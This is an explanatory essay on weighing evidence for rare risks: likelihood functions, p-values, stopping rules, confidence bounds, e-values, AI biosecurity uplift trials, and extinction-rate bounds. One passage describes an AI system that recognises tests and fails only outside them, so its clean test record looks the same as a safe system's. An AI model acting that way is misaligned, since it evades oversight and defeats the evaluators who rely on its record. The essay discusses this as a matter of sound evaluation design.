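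Under their proposal, experimenters publish their raw data with some likelihoods calculated from it, and readers supply the priors. Yudkowsky, in *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, insists that papers should never report posteriors, because a posterior should account for all the relevant evidence and an experimenter can't know what everyone else has found. Another paper might also change the posterior a week later, but the first experiment's likelihoods would stay the same. Both problems largely apply to a company testing its own AI system.

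One can easily combine independent studies by multiplying their likelihood functions. If one experiment favours A over B by 4 to 1 and another by 9 to 1, together they favour it by 36 to 1. Likewise, if a second laboratory runs 500 clean trials of the same AI system, the combined function is (1 − θ)^300 × (1 − θ)^500 = (1 − θ)^800, and the relative likelihood falls to 1/8 at θ = 0.26% instead of 0.69%. P-values can't be multiplied this way, so two results with p-values of 0.05 and 0.01 don't have a combined p-value of 0.0005.

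We can multiply likelihoods across studies only if the studies are independent given the hypothesis. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false scientific findings produced with generative AI, points out that findings from the same model or the same contaminated data are correlated, so more of them soon add almost nothing. Under a common approximation, n results with correlation ρ between every pair carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 300 trials are worth about 19 independent ones, and no number of trials is worth more than 20.

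Yudkowsky also expects likelihoods to weaken the bias towards exciting results. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. This result favours a fair coin over one that lands heads five times in six by 3.8 to 1. A conventional paper would report no significant effect, and a journal might not publish it. A likelihood report would present the result as modest evidence for the fair coin over the biased one. Likelihoods also help when two studies find a significant effect but disagree about its size. A reader who sees only that both results are significant may think the second study has replicated the first, but the two studies' likelihood functions would peak at different effect sizes.

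### Six coin tosses and two stopping rules

Soares and Yudkowsky's main example is a coin that lands HHHHHT, five heads and then a tail. Is it biased towards heads?

Suppose the experimenter planned to toss the coin six times. A fair coin gives at least five heads in 7 of the 64 possible sequences, so the p-value is 7/64, or 0.11. (It is 0.22 if we also count at least five tails as equally extreme, as Yudkowsky does in the dialogue.) Now suppose the experimenter planned to keep tossing until the first tail. A result at least this extreme is one that starts with five heads, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. At the usual 5% level, the result is significant under the second plan but not under the first, even though the sequence of tosses is the same.

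The likelihood function is the same under both plans. If b is the chance of heads, the probability of this sequence is b^5 × (1 − b). That is 6.7% if b = 5/6 and 1.6% if the coin is fair, a ratio of 4.3. Someone who records only the number of heads in six tosses gets 6 × b^5 × (1 − b), because the tail could have come in any of six places. But the factor of 6 is the same for every b, so by the likelihood principle the evidence is equivalent.

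Yudkowsky thinks this is how evidence should work, since the experimenter's private plans have no effect on the coin. But *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that we can ignore the stopping rule only if it doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. Mayo repeats a joke example from the statisticians Edwards, Lindman and Savage about a man who studied how often lions drank at a pool until they chased him away. His reason for stopping is evidence about the lions, so it belongs in the likelihood.

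### Stopping rules and error rates

Frequentists, who judge a statistical method by how often it would lead to errors, reply that the stopping rule matters because it changes that rate. Suppose a researcher measures something whose true average is zero, tests the hypothesis that it is zero at the 5% level after every observation, and plans to stop at the first significant result. Mayo gives the chance that the researcher will have rejected this true hypothesis by a given point.

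| Observations so far | Chance of a false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

A reader who sees "significant at the 5% level" without knowing about the plan will greatly underestimate the risk of error. Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, made this objection to Savage at a forum in 1959. He suspected that Bayesian methods had the same flaw, because the posterior would follow the significance level if the prior for the average were uniform.

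Savage answered with a result about two specific hypotheses chosen in advance. If H₀ is true, the probability of getting evidence that favours H₁ over it by k to 1 or more is at most 1/k. The proof is short. Take the ratio P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₀) for each possible outcome E, and average it using the probabilities under H₀:

Σ P(E | H₀) × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₀)] = Σ P(E | H₁) ≤ 1

If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, the probability that it is k or more is at most 1/k. Otherwise, those cases alone would push the average above 1.

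Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain the result as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes all their money on each observation, which multiplies it by the likelihood ratio. If H₀ is true, the game is at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching $k, whatever rule they use for stopping. The stopping rule therefore cannot push the chance of a false result above this limit for a likelihood ratio between two fixed hypotheses, whereas with repeated significance tests it can bring that chance arbitrarily close to 1.

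A friend of Yudkowsky's tested this with a program that tossed a simulated fair coin up to 300 times. After each toss, it checked whether the results favoured a coin with a 55% chance of heads over a fair one by 20 to 1. This happened at some point in 1.4% of runs, below the bound of 5%.

The AI system's 300 clean trials favour θ = 0.1% over θ = 1% by about 15 to 1. The bound implies that a system with a 1% failure chance would produce evidence this misleading at most 6.6% of the time. The exact figure for a plan of 300 trials is 4.9%, since only a clean record gives a ratio that high. The bound is looser partly because it covers every stopping rule. According to *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025), guarding against all stopping rules can make an analysis much less efficient, which is a waste if everyone knows which rule the testers followed.

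Some frequentists think that likelihoods can miss something even when the stopping rule isn't in question. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf discuss a puzzle in which θ is a whole number and the experiment produces one of three numbers with equal probability: half of θ (rounded down), 2θ, or 2θ + 1. If θ is 10, the result is 5, 20 or 21. Suppose we see 20. Then θ must be 10, 40 or 41, and each gives this result a probability of 1/3, so the likelihoods don't favour any of them. Yet someone who always guesses half the result, rounded down, will be right at least two-thirds of the time, whatever θ is. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf reply that this doesn't count against the likelihood principle, because the principle doesn't tell us how to choose between values of θ. They don't think the example refutes the law of likelihood either. But a person who had to guess would surely want to know this success rate, which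 the likelihood function alone doesn't include.

### Whether likelihoods can be gamed

Yudkowsky also claims that likelihoods have no equivalent of p-hacking, which means adjusting an experiment or its analysis until the p-value looks impressive. He relies on a theorem of probability:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A Bayesian's posterior, averaged over the results they expect, equals their prior. If an experimenter could reliably push them towards H by honest reporting, the Bayesian would have expected this and would already believe H more strongly. This theorem assumes that the reader knows how the report came about and calculates the likelihoods accordingly, but readers of real reports often don't.

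Selective reporting can make likelihood ratios misleading. Suppose a company runs ten batches of 300 trials and publishes only a clean one. If θ is 1%, any single batch has a 4.9% chance of being clean, but the company has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch out of ten. If θ is 0.1%, it is almost certain to get one. Having a clean batch to publish therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only 2.5 to 1, while a reader who doesn't know about the other nine would calculate 15 to 1. Yudkowsky admits that omitting data can deceive people, but the problem still makes his claim much weaker in practice, because leaving out bad results is an easy way to cheat with p-values too. To prevent it, testers would have to register their trials in advance or publish all of them.

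A harder problem arises when someone chooses a hypothesis after seeing the data. Royall imagined turning over the top card of a shuffled deck and finding the ace of diamonds. The card favours a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have given the same support to some other trick deck, so even a normal deck will always produce strong evidence for some trick deck. Birnbaum, who had proved the likelihood principle, gave a similar example and turned against likelihoods as a measure of evidence. *The likelihood principle does not entail a `sure thing', `evil demon'* (2015), a reply to Birnbaum's example, reports that Hacking also changed his mind partly because of such cases.

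The 1/k bound applies only to a hypothesis fixed in advance, so it doesn't help here. If there are m rival hypotheses, the chance that at least one of them has a likelihood at least k times that of the true hypothesis can be as high as m/k. With 52 trick decks and a ratio of 52, the chance is 100%.

Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck, and attributed our disbelief to our low prior for such decks. Yudkowsky gives a similar answer about a coin rigged to produce one exact sequence of 20 tosses. That sequence favours the rigged coin by about a million to one, but there are about a million possible sequences, so the prior for a coin rigged to produce this one should be at least a million times lower. This answer works for a reader who has a prior, but the report was meant to avoid needing one. Mayo also objects that a low prior is the wrong explanation. Two researchers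 may report the same hypothesis, one having predicted it and the other having found it by searching the data. She argues that the hypothesis is equally believable in both cases, but only the first researcher has tested it properly.

One remedy is to fix weights for the rival hypotheses in advance and report the weighted average of their likelihood ratios. With equal weights on the 52 trick decks, the average ratio is (1/52) × 52 = 1, so the ace is no evidence of a trick. Chugg and colleagues show that this average still satisfies the 1/k bound, even if nobody believes the weights. But two analysts who choose different weights can get different answers from the same data. This brings back some of the arbitrariness of a prior, although strong evidence against a true hypothesis remains uncommon whichever weights they fix in advance.

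Likelihoods can also depend on a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the data but isn't what we want to know. Suppose a computer program grades the AI system's answers and catches only a share s of its failures. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − sθ)^300. If the program catches half, the relative likelihood falls to 1/8 at about 1.4% instead of 0.7%. If nobody knows s, we no longer have a single curve for θ. We could average over s, but that requires a prior for s. We could also use whichever s fits the data best for each θ, but s = 0 always fits perfectly, because a program that misses every failure is certain to report none. The curve is then flat, so the 300 clean trials provide no evidence about θ.

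More data can solve this. If testers plant 20 known failures and the program catches them all, the best-fitting s is 1 for every θ up to about 6%, which restores the original curve over the range that matters. Chugg and colleagues warn that ratios between best-fitting values don't generally satisfy the 1/k bound, so this curve has a weaker guarantee than a comparison of two fixed hypotheses.

Finally, the whole statistical model may be wrong. Yudkowsky points out that likelihoods can sometimes reveal this. If even the best hypothesis gives the data a far lower probability than we would expect if that hypothesis were true, the true hypothesis is probably missing from the list. But this check can miss a wrong model. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the fair-coin hypothesis gives that sequence the same probability as any other of the same length, so the hypothesis looks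 no worse than expected.

The check is even less useful for a clean safety record, because a clean record is certain both if the system never fails and if it recognises tests and fails only outside them. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is 1, and it would still be 1 after 300,000 clean trials. *Phantom Evidence* makes the same point about science, where a true finding will nearly always look convincing, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often a false one would too. To distinguish the two hypotheses, testers would need a test that the second kind of system is likely to fail, such as one it can't tell from ordinary use.

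## Significance tests and confidence bounds as reports of evidence

Readers of a likelihood curve must decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. In a significance test, the tester decides this before seeing the data, by choosing a rule for rejecting a hypothesis and calculating how often that rule would reject the hypothesis if it were true. According to Titelbaum, frequentist methods long seemed the only objective way to assess hypotheses with numbers because they need no prior, which is partly why most students still learn them first. Significance testing, which textbooks often teach as a single method, combines ideas from people who disagreed about what a test is for.

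### P-values, error rates and severity

In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the tested hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that our AI system's failure chance θ is at least 1%. If θ is exactly 1%, the chance of zero failures in 300 trials is 4.9%, and if θ is larger, the chance is smaller. Zero failures is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis that 300 trials could give, so the p-value is 0.049.

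For Fisher, a small p-value meant that either something unusual had happened or the hypothesis was false, and he didn't think one test could settle which. *Inferential Statistics as Descriptive Statistics* (Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland, 2018) quotes his remark that "no isolated experiment, however significant in itself" can demonstrate a natural phenomenon.

Neyman and Pearson designed their approach for making decisions. The tester fixes a significance level in advance, say 5%, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than that. In the long run, the tester will reject at most 5% of the true hypotheses they test. Neyman and Pearson also considered a test's power, which is its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis. Under their rule, p-values of 0.049 and 0.0001 lead to the same action. Amrhein and colleagues think this may suit a factory that has to decide whether to stop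 a production line, but they want scientists to report the exact p-value without applying a threshold.

Mayo, who defends significance tests, holds that data support a claim only if they fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. She calls this the severity requirement. After 300 trials without a failure, the claim that θ is below 1% has passed a severe test, because if it were false, the probability of at least one failure would have been at least 95%. The claim that θ is below 0.1% fits the data equally well, but a system with θ = 0.1% would have had only a 26% chance of failing during the trials, so they have barely tested this claim.

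People often mistake a p-value for the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes a quiz in which psychology students and staff read six statements about a result with a p-value of 0.01. All six statements were false, but none of the 44 students and only 6 of the 30 staff members who taught statistics recognised this.

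### The rule of three

We can test every possible value of θ in this way and keep those that a 5% test doesn't reject. The largest value we keep is the 95% upper confidence bound. After n clean trials, it is the solution of

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean trials it gives a bound of 1%, and the exact figure is 0.994%.

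The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers ran 300 trials on different systems and calculated bounds the same way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true failure chance of the system tested. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that θ is below 1% for this particular system. That probability depends on the prior. Someone who started with a uniform prior would end up about 95% sure, while someone who started with a Beta(5, 95) prior, the opinion of a person who has already seen 5 failures in 100 trials, would be only 37% sure.

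By the rule of three, lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A chatbot that answers one test question per second could finish them in five weeks. If each trial needed an hour of an expert's time, the same number would take 1,500 years of full-time work.

The system must also be much safer than the bound to be likely to pass. If its true failure chance is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. Even at one in ten million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once. Testers could plan to allow one failure, but they would then need about 4.7 million trials to reach the same bound.

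More trials don't help if the statistical model is wrong. Amrhein and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once, including the assumption that the measuring device has no loose cables. A p-value of 0.049 may mean that θ is below 1%, but it may also mean that the program grading the answers missed some failures, or that the test questions were easier than the ones real users ask.

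### The same curve with different cut-offs

If 300 trials produce no failures, the p-value for "the failure chance is at least θ" is (1 − θ)^300, which is also the relative likelihood of θ. Likelihoodists and frequentists would therefore publish the same curve, and in practice they would differ mainly in the cutoff they choose.

| Height of the curve | Convention | Failure chances at or beyond the line |
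|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | Royall's "fairly strong" evidence | 0.69% and above |
| 1/20 | 5% significance level | 0.99% and above |
| 1/32 | Royall's "strong" evidence | 1.15% and above |
| 1/100 | 1% significance level | 1.52% and above |

Likelihoodists and frequentists also interpret the height of the curve differently. To a likelihoodist, a height of 0.049 at θ = 1% means the evidence favours a perfect system over one with θ = 1% by about 20 to 1. To a frequentist, it means that a tester who rejects "θ is at least 1%" whenever 300 trials are clean will wrongly reject it at most 4.9% of the time. The stopping rule doesn't change the p-value here, because 300 clean trials are the most extreme result whether the tester planned to run 300 trials or to stop at the first failure.

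The two curves separate as soon as the system fails once. With one failure in 300 trials, the p-value for "θ is at least 1%" is 0.20, while the relative likelihood of θ = 1% is 0.40. The p-value includes the probability of zero failures, a more extreme result that didn't happen. The relative likelihood leaves that probability out and compares θ = 1% with the best-fitting value, which is now 1/300. The dispute between the two schools therefore matters much less for a safety record with no failures than for one with a few.

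### Choosing which hypothesis to test

Suppose a regulator and a company agree on the 300 clean trials, the statistical model and the 5% level. The regulator tests the hypothesis that θ is at least 1%, gets a p-value of 0.049 and rejects the hypothesis. The company tests the hypothesis that the system is safe, which it defines as a θ of at most 0.01%. Only failures could count against this hypothesis, so the p-value is the probability of at least as many failures as were observed. None were observed, so the p-value is 1. The company can truthfully report that it found no significant evidence of danger, but it could have said the same after any clean record, however short.

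| Clean trials | p-value for "θ is at least 1%" | p-value for "θ is at most 0.01%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 3,000 | less than 0.000001 | 1 |

The choice of which hypothesis to test therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. If the company has to reject the hypothesis of danger, it must run enough trials to do so. If the regulator has to reject the hypothesis of safety, a company that wants a reassuring result benefits from small or careless studies. Amrhein and colleagues point out that researchers can select analyses to make a p-value large as well as small, and that a very noisy measurement can hide a real effect.

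Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend putting the burden of proof on those who claim safety. They focus on "uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model compared with ordinary tools such as web search. If researchers find no significant uplift, they should run an equivalence test before calling the model safe. In such a test, they try to reject the hypothesis that the uplift is large enough to matter, just as our regulator tried to reject a failure chance of 1% or more.

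Someone still has to decide how large an effect matters. A test on the 300 trials rejects a θ of 1% but not a θ of 0.1%, and the regulator cannot determine by statistical calculation which of these values is dangerous.

### Power

Suppose testers reject the hypothesis of safety, a θ of at most 0.01%, if they see any failure in 300 trials. They will wrongly reject it at most 3% of the time. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a dangerous system, is 95% if θ is 1%, 78% if θ is 0.5%, and only 26% if θ is 0.1%. With 30 trials, the power is only 26% even if θ is 1%, so about three-quarters of such systems would pass with "no significant evidence of danger".

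For a clean record, these powers are also the severities with which the claims "θ is below 1%", "below 0.5%" and "below 0.1%" have passed. Power and severity generally differ, because testers can calculate power before the trials, while severity depends on the result.

McShane and colleagues quote the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's warning that a large p-value "only means that this particular test did not detect a problem". There may be no problem, the test may not be sensitive enough, or several errors may have cancelled out. A report of "not significant" therefore provides little information about safety unless it also gives the test's power or, better, a confidence interval showing which effects the data rule out.

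Vaccaro and colleagues think safety researchers should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift, and recruiting enough people to detect it with at least 95% power.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on whether AI helps people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. The early experiments were small. In one, the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and the plans didn't differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, cited in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). With so few teams, a p-value of 0.64 is weak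 evidence that the model was harmless.

A larger study started a dispute that is still instructive, although it tested GPT-4, which is long out of date. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 access got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Each participant completed five written tasks, and graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers.

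With GPT-4, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and by 0.25 points for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

That last statement relied on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures in each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the 5% level would still produce 2.5 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Applied to all 50, it would require a p-value below 0.001 for each.

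The correction reduces false alarms but also reduces power. Suppose GPT-4 really raised experts' scores on one task by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this about 79% of the time. At the 0.1% level, it would detect it only about 23% of the time.

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so made no correction, the difference would have been significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that this was the test that mattered. The Bonferroni correction guards against researchers trying many comparisons and reporting whichever one is significant. But OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and accuracy was higher with GPT-4 in nine of the ten comparisons. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,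 identified the correction as the critics' main objection.

Marcus seems right about this. The corrected tests are suited to finding out which tasks GPT-4 helps with, while the study's main purpose was to find out whether it helps at all. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which is as unlikely as five fair coin flips all landing heads, or 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the stronger ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they could have raised all five scores. He also observed that on one task 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to it about 17% of the time.

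OpenAI warned that standard corrections minimise false positives, while false negatives may do far more harm in a safety test. It also said nobody knew how large a gain in accuracy would be dangerous. A significant result wouldn't have established that threshold either. Vaccaro and colleagues now advise researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the correction.

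### Novices in a laboratory

Written answers can't show whether AI helps people carry out physical work. The research organisation Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with some of the models' safety filters off. The people assessing the work didn't know which group each participant was in.

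The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The test therefore did not reject the hypothesis of no uplift.

The trial also had little chance of rejecting the hypothesis of no uplift unless the uplift was large. It was planned to have 90% power if the success rate was 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the 6.6% success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling.

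The confidence interval is more informative. The ratio of the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore rejects the hypothesis that these models tripled novices' chance of success, but not that they doubled it. It also rejects the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a safety concern. This could somewhat reassure a regulator worried about a fivefold uplift, but not one worried about a twofold uplift.

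Results for the individual tasks were somewhat more favourable to AI. On one basic laboratory skill, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The p-values fall on opposite sides of the 5% level, but the ratios of the groups' success rates are almost the same, 1.25 and 1.28. McShane and colleagues object to significance thresholds partly because they lead people to treat such similar results as opposites. Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across the individual tasks, arguing that each task measured a separate skill, so a correction would have been too conservative.

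After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis. Their model pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, given the prior and the model.) The observed ratio for the same outcome was 0.79. The pooled estimate is above 1 because it also uses the other results, most of which favoured AI. For a typical new task of this kind, the model estimated a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

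These figures are easier to use than a p-value because they are probabilities of what people want to know. But they depend on the assumption that the five tasks are similar enough to pool, and on priors, although Hong and colleagues chose priors meant to have little influence.

People who followed the trial did change their minds. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a senior author of the trial wrote that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they saw the result and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that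 if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the probability of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

The result applies to the models of mid-2025 as novices used them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, focusing on a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step correctly. Only 12 of them went on to complete the task, which suggested that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The AI models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no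 longer made several of the same mistakes. A confidence interval from the 2025 trial can't account for that change, because it covers only random variation among the trial's participants.

### Later trials

AI has made a much clearer difference on work that novices can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% when they could use language models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. Either way, the interval is well above 1, so a test would easily reject the hypothesis of no uplift.

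Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tried to set the standard of proof before running their study. They asked non-experts to write attack plans with or without an AI model, and had specialists grade the plans without knowing who had used the model. They defined material uplift as an improvement over public tools that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Only the radiological domain met this standard, while the chemical, biological and nuclear domains did not. Setting the criteria in advance makes this finding more credible. But the burden of proof still lies with those who suspect danger, so failing to confirm uplift in the other three domains doesn't show there was none.

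A recent company report shows how weak such evidence can be. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helps novices plan biological work more than the already available Kimi K3 does. Reflection calls the study "not statistically significant" and lists this among the study's limitations, but still used it as one input when judging the risk of releasing Beam. A small trial would be expected to find no significant difference if Beam added nothing, but it would often find none even if Beam added a good deal.

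### E-values

After a disappointing or ambiguous trial, researchers want to collect more data. Hong and colleagues, for example, might have liked to recruit another hundred people once they saw how few had finished. Statisticians have developed e-values, which let researchers add data without the extra false rejections that repeated significance tests cause.

An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data by a rule chosen in advance, and its average is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis. By the 1/k bound, a tester who rejects whenever the e-value is 20 or more will reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. A likelihood ratio against a single fixed hypothesis is one example of an e-value.

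To test the hypothesis that θ is at least 1%, we could start with a score of 1 and update it after each trial. We multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, if the trial is clean, and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, if the system fails. If θ is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.001/0.01) = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

If θ is higher, failures are more common and the average multiplier is below 1. The score therefore does not grow on average if the hypothesis is true, and the bound holds even if the testers check the score after every trial and stop whenever they like.

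This freedom requires some extra trials. After 300 clean trials the score is 15, which isn't enough to reject the hypothesis. Reaching the required 20 takes 332 clean trials, while the ordinary 5% test needs only 299. But if the system fails once along the way, the testers can carry on, and they will reach 20 after 586 clean trials in total. With the ordinary test, they would have had to plan for that failure from the beginning.

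The testers could also choose a bolder rule that multiplies the score by 1/0.99 after each clean trial and by 0 after a failure. For a clean record, this score is 1 divided by the p-value, so it also reaches 20 after 299 trials. After a single failure, it would stay at zero however safe the system later proved to be. The better rule depends on how safe the testers expect the system to be, but the only harm from a poor choice is wasted trials.

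Researchers can also multiply e-values from successive studies, even if the result of one study prompted the next. This would suit the proposal in METR's commentary for large laboratory trials about every six months. But each trial would test newer models, which limits what researchers could conclude from the product. If the hypothesis in every trial is that AI gives no uplift, a large product is evidence that at least one model helps. If the hypothesis is that AI at least triples novices' success, a large product is evidence only that at least one model falls short of that, and that model might be the oldest.

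## Risk bounds drawn from survival: human extinction and particle colliders

Scientists have published prior-free bounds on the risk of two catastrophes that have never happened, human extinction from natural causes and the destruction of Earth by a particle collider. Nobody can repeat human history the way researchers can repeat a laboratory trial with more people, and an extinction would leave no one to report it. In both cases, the scientists reasoned from what has survived so far.

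### 200,000 years without an extinction

We can treat each year of human existence as a trial in which extinction would be the failure. Let μ (mu) be the chance of natural extinction in any one year, and assume that it is the same every year. As with the AI system's clean trials, the probability of surviving t years is (1 − μ)^t, and for small μ

(1 − μ)^t ≈ e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this likelihood function with t = 200,000, the approximate age in years of some Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern humans. The curve is close to 1 when μ is tiny and falls as μ grows. It reaches 1/10 at

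μ = ln 10 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

or about 1 in 87,000 a year. It reaches one in a million at μ = ln 1,000,000 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,500, which they give as 1 in 14,000. (They measure relative likelihood against a rate of 1 in 100 million instead of zero, but this changes the figures by only about 0.2%.)

The bounds become lower if we count more of our ancestors as human and assume that they faced the same risk.

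| Start of the record | Years survived | Relative likelihood 1/10 | Relative likelihood one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require a list of hazards. An estimate that adds up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on will miss any danger scientists haven't discovered, but a bound based on human survival covers such dangers because our ancestors had to survive them too.

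### "Likely" and "almost guaranteed"

In their abstract, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the annual risk "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000 and "likely" to be below 1 in 87,000. But the second bound rests on a relative likelihood of 1/10, which means only that humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000. We need a prior to conclude that the risk is probably lower than that.

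With a uniform prior for μ, the posterior probability that the risk is below 1 in 87,000 is 90%, so "likely" is fair. But suppose someone was 99% sure beforehand that the risk was 1 in 80,000, and gave the remaining 1% to a risk close to zero. Humanity's survival has a probability of about 8% under the first hypothesis and nearly 100% under the second, so the odds for the first fall from 99:1 to about 8:1. The person is still 89% sure that the risk is above 1 in 87,000.

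"Almost guaranteed" is easier to defend. To still believe in a risk above 1 in 14,000 after seeing the evidence, a person would have to start with odds of around a million to one in favour of that risk over one close to zero. Few people hold such a prior, so in practice the evidence outweighs the differences between people's priors.

In their conclusion, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the same two bounds hold with "modest confidence" and "near certainty". A frequentist could accept the first phrase, because the likelihood curve for a clean record is also the curve of p-values, which makes 1 in 87,000 a 90% upper confidence bound. A species facing a higher risk than that has less than a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years and wrongly publishing this bound. But this guarantee applies to all species, including those that die out before they can publish anything. Among those that survive to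 publish, the share of wrong bounds could be much higher.

### Only survivors can look back

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from observing them. Anyone who studies the past will find that their own ancestors survived, however dangerous it was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for this. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further stage, such as developing language or science, before anyone could estimate extinction rates. They then calculated the probability of a 200,000-year record given that humanity reached this stage before going extinct. They tried four models of how long the stage takes to reach:

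1. It depends on a single chance event that is equally probable every year, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible.
2. It depends on a single event that becomes more probable over time, for instance because the population grows.
3. It requires several chance events in sequence, such as advances in tools, culture and language.
4. It takes a fixed time, with no element of chance.

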